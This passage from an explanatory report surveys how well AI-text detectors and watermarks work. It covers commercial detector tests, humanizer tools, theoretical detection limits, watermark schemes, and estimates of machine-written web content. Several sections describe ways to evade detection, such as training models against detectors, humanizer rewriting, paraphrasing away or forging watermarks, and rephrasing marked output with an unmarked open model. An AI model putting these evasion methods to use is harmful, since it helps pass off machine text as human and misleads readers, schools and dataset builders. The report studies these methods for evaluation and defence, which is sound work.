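Having examples from every version didn't solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno first ran 23 detectors, one per version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught nearly all the rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, compared with about 21% if the detectors' false alarms had been independent. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting one joint threshold for the 23 detectors reduced their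 false alarms to a similar level, but they then missed a sixth of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it too missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

### Conflicting tests of commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the best results for a commercial detector in an independent test. Its 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and the machine text came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse. It did slightly worse on short passages, and running the machine text through the humanizer StealthGPT had little effect on its accuracy. GPTZero and Originality also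 did well on ordinary machine text, but humanized text fooled them more often. Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% and still detect AI text accurately.

A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reported nearly the reverse. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote or replaced 642 published abstracts, and the humanizer Undetectable AI reworked the results. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of the humanized versions. Before the abstracts were humanized, Pangram had caught about 97% of the new ones Gemini wrote from the article. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so poor general accuracy alone does not explain the misses.

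The choice of humanizer may explain much of the conflict. Masrour and colleagues retrained their detector on output from eight humanizers, including StealthGPT. They left out Undetectable AI, which they had ranked in the worst group, because adding the weaker tools raised the false-positive rate. If Pangram trained its commercial product the same way, the product had been trained on the humanizer Jabarian and Imas used but not on the one in the later study. This is only a plausible explanation, because both the detector and the humanizers have changed since.

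Undetectable AI also gave very different results in two tests in 2026. It rarely got past the detectors in the October leaderboard round that Wang and colleagues analysed. That round used essays, e-mails and marketing copy rather than abstracts, and the tool's settings and the mix of detectors may also have differed. A humanizer's success in one test is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on other texts or a few months later.

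QuillBot's detector shows a similar gap between tests. On the RAID leaderboard, it catches 98.1% of machine text, including deliberately altered text, at a threshold that flags 1% of human text. In *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026) asked Gemini to rewrite 991 AI-generated answers in the style of named authors, and QuillBot's median AI score fell from 100% to 0%. This experiment is hard to interpret because the rewrites were about four times as long as the originals and nobody checked whether they kept the meaning. The experiment also had no plain paraphrase for comparison, and 269 of the originals had already scored below 20%.

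RAID's alterations are public, so developers can train on them, as Masrour and colleagues did with a small sample. A high rank on the leaderboard is therefore good evidence that a detector can handle those alterations, but weaker evidence that it can handle new ones. Li and colleagues trained a detector on 10.3 million examples, including many AI rewrites. It caught 99.7% of the text from four models not in its training data, while flagging 1% of human texts. On AI text that human experts had edited, its AUROC was only 0.82.

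### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

Light rewriting sometimes makes machine-written text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a small language model lightly rewrite 200 machine-written answers from each of two collections, then rewrite them again more heavily. They scored every version with five trained detectors. The light rewrite raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of detector and collection, but the heavy rewrite left it below its starting level in eight. Baidya and colleagues suggest that light rewriting adds the rewriting model's own patterns to those already in the text. They used older, open detectors and text from older models, so the result may not hold for current commercial products.

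A detector's AUROC can rise even as it catches less machine text. Shill and Nandi ran machine text once through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023. The AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, but all nine caught less at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts. For Binoculars, the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while the share of machine text caught fell from 74% to 68%.

Paraphrasing can improve a detector's ranking of texts and still reduce the number of machine texts it catches, if it makes their scores more alike. Suppose three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, two machine texts score 0.2 and 0.95, and the threshold is 0.9. The detector scores the machine text higher in four of the six human-machine pairs and catches one machine text. If paraphrasing moves both machine texts to 0.7, the detector ranks all six pairs correctly but catches neither machine text.

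Shill and Nandi also applied each alteration to the human texts, because people run their own writing through grammar checkers and reformat it too. In the usual design, which alters only machine text, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration showed a higher AUROC. When the human texts were altered too, none showed a significant gain. The detectors had partly been responding to the alteration itself. In the worst cases, inserting invisible characters led a detector to flag every human document. Stripping out the characters solved that problem, but replacing words with synonyms still helped machine text evade several detectors, and no clean-up step could reverse the substitutions.

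### Base models and the traces of chatbot training

Xu and colleagues had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B continue 256 opening sentences written by people. GPTZero and Pangram rated the base version's unaltered text as far more human than the instruction-tuned version's unaltered text. The pattern held with 256 AI-written openings and with Qwen3-8B, though continuations of human sentences were rated slightly more human.

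Xu and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary educational web pages, without using any detector. The models regained much of their lost human-likeness. This is good evidence that the detectors respond to traces of instruction tuning, and that a little ordinary training can weaken those traces.

Some detectors can identify text from base models. Masrour and colleagues left base models out of their training data because few people use them and their output is of lower quality, so the gap may partly reflect what Pangram's developers chose to collect. In Nicks and colleagues' 2024 comparison, Originality detected text from the base version of Llama-2 almost perfectly, while GPTZero did little better than chance. Hu and colleagues found that a detector trained on the chatbot Vicuna did 95% as well on text from LLaMA, its base model, as one trained on LLaMA itself.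 A detector trained on LLaMA did 68% as well on Vicuna's text as one trained on Vicuna. Whether any detector can keep up as base models come closer to human writing is partly a theoretical question.

Xu and colleagues then used the finding to build a humanizer. They lightly trained models to turn AI paraphrases back into the original human passages, then ran 256 AI-written texts through these models up to ten times. With each pass, detectors tended to score the texts as more human, and the texts drifted further from their original meaning, as rated by GPT-5-nano on a scale from 0 to 10. Larger models preserved meaning better up to about 4 billion parameters, after which size made little difference.

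One example shows the limits of that rating. A short news item reported that police had apologised for a sandcastle "crime scene" built during a training exercise. After ten passes, both detectors gave the rewrite a human score of 100%, and GPT-5-nano rated its meaning 9 out of 10. But the rewrite had moved an earlier controversy from 2016 to November 2018 and claimed that someone had filmed the officers, which the original didn't mention. Rewriting may therefore lose more content than the published trade-off suggests.

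Even so, this humanizer kept more meaning at a given level of evasion than any other method in the comparison. The paraphraser that Ranganath and Ramesh had trained against open detectors had little success against GPTZero or Pangram. The new method also failed when Xu and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The text kept its meaning, but its human scores stayed low. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's service adds its own chatbot training, but they couldn't check.

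### What decides the lead

The side with more recent examples of the other's work tends to be ahead. Evaders can get such examples more easily. A humanizer vendor can buy a detector's verdict for a few cents, and a user can check a rewrite before submitting it and try again if it fails. A detector company often first encounters a new humanizer in unlabelled texts that its customers submit. Once it has labelled examples, it can catch up quickly. Li and colleagues' detector can add a new family of models from about 64 documents, without full retraining.

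Who is ahead also depends on how many false alarms the detector's user can accept. The 23 detectors that together flagged 11.9% of human abstracts would be useless to a university that accuses students based on a flag. Someone filtering web pages might accept losing that much human text if enough remained. The same evasive article could therefore escape detection at the university but be removed by the web filter.

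An archived copy of evasive text stays the same while detectors keep changing, so a company that screens the archive years later can use detectors that the writer could not have tested the text against. But the company would need detectors for old models as well as new ones. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, the detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

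## How far detection can go in principle

Many of the failures described so far were specific to particular detectors, and developers could correct them by training on newer examples. Even the best possible detector would still make some errors, because a person and a model can write the same sentence. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC that depends only on how far apart the distributions of human and machine text are.

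Their measure of the gap is the total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. If 3% of a model's answers and 1% of people's answers open with the word "Certainly", the TV between them is at least 0.02. It is higher if any other set of texts, however complicated, has a larger difference. The TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

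### Deriving the bound

At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The share of machine text it catches is the probability of that set under the machine distribution, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under the human distribution. These two probabilities can't differ by more than TV, so

share caught ≤ false-positive rate + TV

As the threshold becomes more lenient, the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1 and the share caught rises with it. AUROC equals the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the false-positive rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, climbs in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. Above it lies a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, and everything else in the unit square lies below. Therefore

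AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text a detector can catch while flagging 1% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Even the best detector may not reach these limits. Suppose a person flips a fair coin and a machine flips one that lands heads 60% of the time. The TV for a single flip is 0.1. The best detector scores heads as more machine-like than tails, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

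### What the bound leaves open

The proof makes no assumption about how the detector works or who the writers are. It covers human and machine writing in general, as well as the narrower case of one student's essays and the output of a model trained to imitate that student. It does assume that the detector is given only one text, without drafts or other work by the same author.

The theorem also doesn't give a value for TV, and nobody can calculate it for real writing because there are too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each. Sadasivan and colleagues offered some evidence, from simulated data and rough estimates, that more advanced models can come closer to human text. This suggests that detection is getting harder, but it doesn't show how much harder it has become.

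Solving the inequality for TV shows why present detectors needn't fail. A detector can have an AUROC of A only if TV is at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). The commercial detector Originality had an AUROC of 0.99 on text from the original Llama-2, so the TV between that text and human writing was at least 0.86. A low AUROC doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may be poor. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, detectors trained only on Meta's earlier models missed almost all of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while a set of detectors that included one trained on Muse-Glimmer caught nearly all of the same texts, even though the texts' TV from human writing hadn't changed.

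A small TV would also limit how much worse machine text could be, because TV bounds the difference in how often any feature occurs, including errors. If TV were 0.02, the share of machine texts with a wrong date could exceed the human share by at most 2 percentage points. A generator that passed every possible detector would therefore be about as accurate and varied as the human writers in the comparison. Passing the seven commercial detectors on a leaderboard is much weaker evidence of accuracy and variety, because those detectors respond to only some of the differences between human and machine text.

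### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can examine more than one text. Their example is a social media account that may be a bot. An investigator can collect hundreds of its posts, and the relevant TV is then the distance between whole collections of human and machine posts. If the two sources differ at all, this distance approaches 1 as the collection grows.

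As an example, the table gives the approximate AUROC of a detector that counts heads to distinguish each of two biased coins from a fair one.

| Number of flips | Coin with 60% heads (TV of one flip: 0.1) | Coin with 55% heads (TV of one flip: 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.998 | 0.92 |

In 100 flips, the 60% coin gives 10 more heads than the fair coin on average, while chance typically moves each count by about 5. In 400 flips, the average difference is 40 and the typical chance variation is 10. The difference grows in proportion to the number of flips, but chance variation grows with the square root of that number. The 55% coin has half the bias of the 60% coin, so it needs four times as many flips to reach the same AUROC.

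Chakraborty and colleagues give the same rate for text. If δ is the TV for one text and ε is the AUROC the investigator wants, the number of texts needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving the gap quadruples the number of texts needed, so a gap of 0.01 takes 100 times as many as a gap of 0.1. This rate applies to small differences in how often people and models do the same things. A habit that no person shares would take fewer texts to detect. If a model used a phrase that no person would write in one text out of ten, an investigator who read 22 texts would have a 90% chance of finding it.

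The basic version of the theorem assumes that the texts are independent and all come from one source. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent texts. Real accounts can mix human and model posts. If a model writes only a tenth of the posts and a person writes the rest, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size and the investigator needs about 100 times as many posts.

A long document works somewhat like a collection of short ones, since each sentence adds evidence. For a given kind of writing, more text can't reduce the total variation distance, because a detector could always ignore the extra words. How much longer text helps depends on the detector. Longer passages helped RoBERTa-large far less after Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2 to evade it.

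### Style that survives evasion

Training against a detector could remove most of the difference between human and machine text, or only the part that the detector measures. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested which of these happens in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*. Their detector, StyleDetect, uses an embedding model that represents style instead of meaning, so texts by one author get similar vectors even when their topics differ. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 examples of machine writing.

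Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated Nicks and colleagues' method on three open chatbots that wrote Reddit comments. Their target detectors included Fast-DetectGPT, a faster relative of DetectGPT. As a control, they built SemDetect, which uses the same 100 examples as StyleDetect but compares meaning instead of style. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three chatbots.

| Chatbots trained against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
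|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT lowered its AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35, well below chance, but StyleDetect's stayed near 0.96, which by the bound requires a total variation distance of at least 0.72. The evasive comments were still far from human ones, even though two widely used detectors tended to rate them as more human than comments people wrote. Training directly against StyleDetect also had almost no effect on its AUROC.

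The comparison favours StyleDetect because its 100 examples came from the original version of each chatbot. A school or publisher usually has no such examples and may not know which model to suspect. Rivera Soto and colleagues chose this design to find out whether the original model's style remained after the training. SemDetect scored much lower, so the examples alone don't explain the result. StyleDetect also remained effective in a further test with examples from other models.

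Rewriting weakened detection a little more. On a second set of comments, StyleDetect's AUROC was 0.98 before any changes, 0.99 after GPT-4o-mini paraphrased them, and 0.89 after DIPPER did. It was lowest, at 0.87, after rewriting by TinyStyler, a small model that imitates a chosen author's style. But TinyStyler's rewriting raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92.

Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that training against a generic detector leaves style intact because there is no single human style to move towards. They built a paraphraser that imitates a particular person's writing from 16 samples, and also trained it to evade a detector of its own output. One of its comments begins "Lol yea it was killing me I was so pumped". None of nine detectors, including three based on style, could reliably tell the paraphraser's output from human writing when given only one document.

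Averaging each detector's scores over several documents restored detection. A chatbot trained against Fast-DetectGPT could be detected from five Reddit comments. The new paraphraser evaded detection up to about 50 comments on Reddit, where its training data came from, but five documents were enough to detect it on blogs. These results fit the theory well, since the paraphraser had reduced the gap without closing it.

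The paraphraser also had drawbacks. Its output had an average similarity of 0.85 to the original text, compared with 0.93 for a plain paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini, though neither score measures factual accuracy. It took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as the chatbot trained against Fast-DetectGPT.

Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend judging a source by several documents, especially where a false accusation could harm someone. Schools keep students' earlier essays, conferences can pool one reviewer's reports, and platforms hold users' past posts. But this method requires knowing which texts came from the same source, which is hard when a firm publishes each article under a different invented name.

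### Watermarks

Developers can also create a difference on purpose. A watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but that anyone with a secret key can test for. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced a simple version that works as follows:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator.
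2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example of equal size.
3. The software raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount, and the model then draws a token as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text without running the model. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about half the time. For a text of T tokens, the test statistic is

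z = (green tokens − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30/√50, or 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which only about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would exceed by chance. If a paraphrase lowers the count to 115, z falls to 2.12 and the test no longer flags the text. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the paraphrase would also flag about 1.7% of human writing.

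A longer text can make up for the loss. With the same proportion of green tokens, a paraphrase of 800 tokens would have 460 green ones, and z would return to 4.24. As with the coins, when the excess proportion is halved, it takes four times as many tokens to reach the same z.

The experiments used a stronger mark than this example. Passages of 200 tokens from a small open model had 159.5 green tokens on average, and 98.4% of the passages passed the threshold. The mark also remains detectable after light editing. Since each token determines the lists for the next one, an attacker who knows the rule can turn up to two tokens red with each change. If such an attacker changed 200 tokens in an entirely green 1,000-token text, at least 600 tokens would stay green, and z would still be at least 6.3.

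Someone with the key to a watermark could identify a model's marked output even if the model reproduced human writing perfectly. Detection then depends on the total variation distance between marked and unmarked text for a person who has the key, and the developer can increase that distance.

The method needs the model to have more than one plausible word to choose from. After "Barack", a model will almost always write "Obama", whichever list the name is on. Computer code and short factual answers contain many such forced choices.

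Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text uses the key differently. The model draws several candidate tokens from its ordinary probabilities, and a tournament picks one. In each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher score wins. In one setting, each response taken alone has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

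In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text in that setting on two open models. The watermark changed prose no more than a different random seed did. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked text, the detection test caught only 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code, where most of the samples were also short, the AUROC was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other.

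### Removing and forging a watermark

Rewriting is a greater threat to watermarks than light editing. Sadasivan and colleagues ran watermarked news passages of about 300 tokens through a paraphraser, DIPPER, several times. With false positives held at 1%, the share of passages that a watermark test caught fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave about 70% of the paraphrases a 4 or 5 out of 5 for keeping the content.

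*Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) starts from the result that strong watermarking is impossible against someone who keeps adapting the text to remove the mark. Nemecek and colleagues explain that the proof assumes an attacker who can generate rewrites and judge their quality. Such an attacker can keep making changes that preserve quality until no mark is left. Real attackers may lack the patience or a good enough way to judge quality, but a humanizer already provides much of what they need.

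Watermarks can also produce false evidence against people. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a marked model many times, worked out part of its pattern, and showed that a person could use this to write text that tests as machine-made. Ordinary use can have a similar result. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that when its chatbot Claude translates a person's writing, the translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A mark is therefore evidence that a model processed the text, but not that it supplied the ideas.

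### Which generators carry watermarks

European law has made watermarks much more common. The EU AI Act has required developers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Nemecek and colleagues report that about 190 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Signing doesn't mean that a company already watermarks its text.

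Google has used SynthID-Text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of the same method worldwide. By early December 2026, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for all its current models and several older ones. The mark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a user changes the temperature or top-p setting.

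In October, OpenAI announced a narrower approach, a watermark called textGrain for eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). API customers can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default for them. In OpenAI's tests on psychology text, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. Detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. These rates are higher than those Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text, but the models, texts and detectors were all different.

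Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for Claude's watermark without the key, by giving the model many strings of digits and asking it to choose one of four words after each. A watermark should make certain words more likely after certain strings. A published test of this kind found nothing in ten initial attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found a strong pattern, but Fable had refused some strings more often than others, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance.

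The best evidence came from Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic began to watermark between September and November. On identical prompts, the model's responses showed almost no pattern before the change and a pattern much like Fable's afterwards. Responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no pattern, although Anthropic lists that model as watermarked too. Only Anthropic's detector could determine whether the responses contain its watermark.

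Both companies restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic offers a private preview to groups such as regulators, researchers and news organisations, and OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this family of watermarks in 2022, said he was "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

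Each company also has its own keys, so someone with a text of unknown origin would need to check it with every company. False alarms would then add up, as they did with Nakajima and Mizuno's 23 detectors. Twenty independent watermark tests at the strict threshold of z = 4 would together flag only about 0.06% of human texts, but they would miss more short or edited watermarked texts than tests at a looser threshold.

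### Models without a watermark

Sadasivan and colleagues warned in 2023 that watermarks would work against misuse only if all the major generators had them, since people who want to avoid a watermark can choose a model without one. Open models make this easy, because people who download a model and run it themselves, rather than using a chatbot on a company's servers, control how the software picks each token and can leave the watermark out. Some methods train the watermark into the model's weights instead, but that doesn't affect unmarked copies people have already downloaded.

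An unmarked model can also rewrite the output of a marked one. A firm could have the best available chatbot write an article, then run a small open model on its own computer to rephrase it. The open model would choose most of the final words, so little of the chatbot's watermark would remain. A humanizer built on an open model weakens watermarks in the same way, whether or not its vendor intends it to.

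Watermark tests are most useful for text that nobody has tried to disguise, such as a chatbot's answer that someone pastes directly onto a website. If a test finds no mark, the text could still have come from an open model, a rewriting tool or ChatGPT outside the EU. It could also be older than the watermark. Most of the chatbot text that web archives collected between late 2022 and mid-2026 has no mark, and developers can't add one to those copies now.

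## How evasive text passes filters and enters datasets

Most chatbot text in web archives has no watermark, so dataset builders who want to exclude it have to rely on detectors or on filters that serve some other purpose. Both change what kinds of text remain, as well as how much.

### What a filter does to the mix

In this example with invented numbers, a dataset builder collects 1,000,000 web pages. People wrote 650,000 of them, and machines wrote the rest, of which 315,000 contain ordinary chatbot text and 35,000 contain evasive text. The builder discards every page that a detector flags.

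| Type of page | Before | Share removed | Removed | Left | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 650,000 | 1% | 6,500 | 643,500 | 93.6% |
| Ordinary machine | 315,000 | 95% | 299,250 | 15,750 | 2.3% |
| Evasive | 35,000 | 20% | 7,000 | 28,000 | 4.1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 31.3% | 312,750 | 687,250 | 100% |

The filter cuts the machine share of the dataset from 35% to 6.4%, but evasive pages rise from 10% to 64% of the machine text. They also rise from 3.5% to 4.1% of the whole dataset, because the filter removes a fifth of them and nearly a third of everything else. Running the same detector again would not catch these pages, since every remaining page has already passed it.

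The detector also underestimates how much machine text there was originally. It flags 31.3% of the pages when the true share is 35%. A standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share and divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate. If the builder measured the catch rate on ordinary chatbot text, this gives (31.3 − 1)/(95 − 1), or 32.2%. To get 35%, the builder would need the catch rate for all machine text on the web, here 87.5%, which depends on how much of that text is evasive.

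An increase in evasion can look like a fall in machine text. If the number of evasive pages doubled to 70,000 while the total number of machine-written pages stayed at 350,000, the detector would flag just under 29% of the pages.

Catch rates for evasive text vary widely. In the tests of Pangram described earlier, the detector caught nearly all the output of some humanizers and less than 4% of another's. The false-positive rate may also be higher than 1% on web pages. Visokay and colleagues set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human text in benchmarks, then ran it on pages archived before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. A dataset builder who filtered at that setting would lose those human-written pages.

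### How much of the web is machine-written

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimated the AI-generated share of newly published websites. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They spread the sample across dates, file types, domain endings such as .com, and levels within a site so that heavily archived sites would not dominate. They took the oldest copy of each address, kept it if it was in English, and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram v3 if that paragraph had at least 100 words.

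The detector found almost no machine text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

Dolezal and colleagues then tested six common fears about machine text. For each fear, they calculated a monthly measure and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's AI score. They also asked 853 US adults about the same fears, with about 300 answering each question. The p-value in the table is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the measure and the AI score were unrelated.

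| Feared change | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | p-value | Adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 61% |
| More false statements | Share of checked claims that were wrong | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75% |
| More cheerful tone | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72% |
| Fewer links to sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 70% |
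| More padding | How far the text could be compressed | −0.02 | 0.89 | 61% |
| More uniform style | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83% |

The data supported only the fears about ideas and tone. Pages that the detector classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant fall in factual accuracy or variety of style.

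The accuracy result is weak evidence that machine text does no harm. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, and some articles went to more than one person, so the sample was at most 250 articles, or about eight a month, with up to five claims from each. A monthly error rate based on fewer than 40 claims varies a lot by chance. With 33 months of data, a correlation is also significant only if it reaches about 0.34 in either direction, so a moderate rise in errors could have gone unnoticed. The positive findings have a different weakness. The AI share rose through most of the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose over the same years.

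### What these estimates miss

Dolezal and colleagues chose Pangram after comparing four detectors on texts of different lengths, in different languages and from different models, with and without web formatting. None of these tests used text rewritten to evade detection. Pangram failed to detect text from the two oldest models in the comparison, both base models, as one would expect from Xu and colleagues' results.

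If evasive pages pass the detector, the true machine share is higher than 35%. The study also counts these pages as human. Its comparisons of meaning and tone are therefore between detected machine text and everything else, and they provide little evidence of how humanized pages differ from human ones.

Three later estimates draw on Common Crawl. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, ran the open version of Pangram on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Visokay and colleagues used the same detector on pages in all languages, added Binoculars for English, and corrected for both detectors' errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole websites by combining Binoculars scores from 15 pages per site.

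| Study | What it counted | Date | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
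| He and colleagues | English websites written mostly by machine | January to July 2026 | 21% |

Some of these figures differ because they measure different things. A crawl contains many pages from before 2022, so the share of machine-generated pages is lower in the whole crawl than among new pages. But this doesn't explain why Bestvater and colleagues found that 10% of English pages were machine-generated and Visokay and colleagues found 33%, when both used the same detector on the same archive a month apart.

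The two teams used the detector differently. Bestvater and colleagues chose a setting that flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English pages in Visokay and colleagues' study, so they probably also caught less machine text. Visokay and colleagues also extracted each page's main text first, dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, and adjusted their estimate upward for machine text the detector missed. These choices may explain much of the gap.

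Both 35% figures come from detectors made by Pangram, so they are not independent confirmation. Visokay and colleagues found that the commercial and open versions of Pangram tend to miss the same texts, so they left the commercial one out of their main estimate. If a humanizer gets past both versions, studies that use either one will produce matching figures that are too low. Pew Research Center also notes that only 10% to 15% of pages in each crawl have a publication date, and that these are not a random subset.

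Correcting for detector errors doesn't fully solve this. The model used by Visokay and colleagues assumes that its two detectors miss machine text independently, so passing both counts as strong evidence that a page has a human author. On one benchmark the misses were moderately correlated, which the researchers say biases their estimate downward. Evasive text is likely to strengthen the correlation, since text made to evade one detector often evades others. The researchers also explain that their model can distinguish a fall in the catch rate after 2022 from a fall in machine text only by assuming in advance how far the catch rate is likely to shift.

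### Newer models and the cost of detection

An estimate can fall when a detector becomes outdated, as the results from He and colleagues show. The share of new sites they classified as mostly machine-written rose from 2% in late 2022 to 25% in the first half of 2025, then dipped. In Visokay and colleagues' data, by contrast, the machine-written share of all pages grew faster after January 2025 than before.

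He and his colleagues suspect that newer models caused the dip. In tests on sites from 2025 and earlier, their method missed about 2% of machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human ones. In September 2026 they made 67 sites with the website builder Wix, which had recently overhauled its AI tools, and the method missed all of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other recent models. Although nobody had rewritten this text to evade detection, it has the same effect on a filter that relies on Binoculars as the evasive pages in the example above.

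Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but He and colleagues calculate that classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. At 15 pages per site, Pangram costs about 7 cents per page and Binoculars about 0.02 cents. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to score, according to Visokay and colleagues. At those prices, screening one snapshot would cost over $100 million with Pangram and about $320,000 with Binoculars. A large laboratory could negotiate a discount or build its own detector, but a small team producing an open dataset may be able to afford only the kind of detector that text from newer models already evades.

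### Where the machine text is

Dataset builders can also avoid machine text by selecting websites rather than judging individual pages. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-connected domains link to them. In August 2026, machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group and 27.5% in the least central. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. Selection by source resists rewriting better than a detector does, because a humanizer can change a page's text but not its domain.

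However, this method excludes most of the web. The most central group holds only 2.7% of the pages. About 70% are in the two least central groups, which include the small businesses, local organisations and personal sites that contribute much of the web's variety.

An old domain doesn't guarantee human writing either. In a study of 2,470 mostly machine-written sites from Bing search results, He and colleagues found that two-thirds had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023. About a third of those older sites had been inactive or nearly empty before someone filled them with machine text. CGS.org, for instance, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos.

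### Quality filters as discriminators

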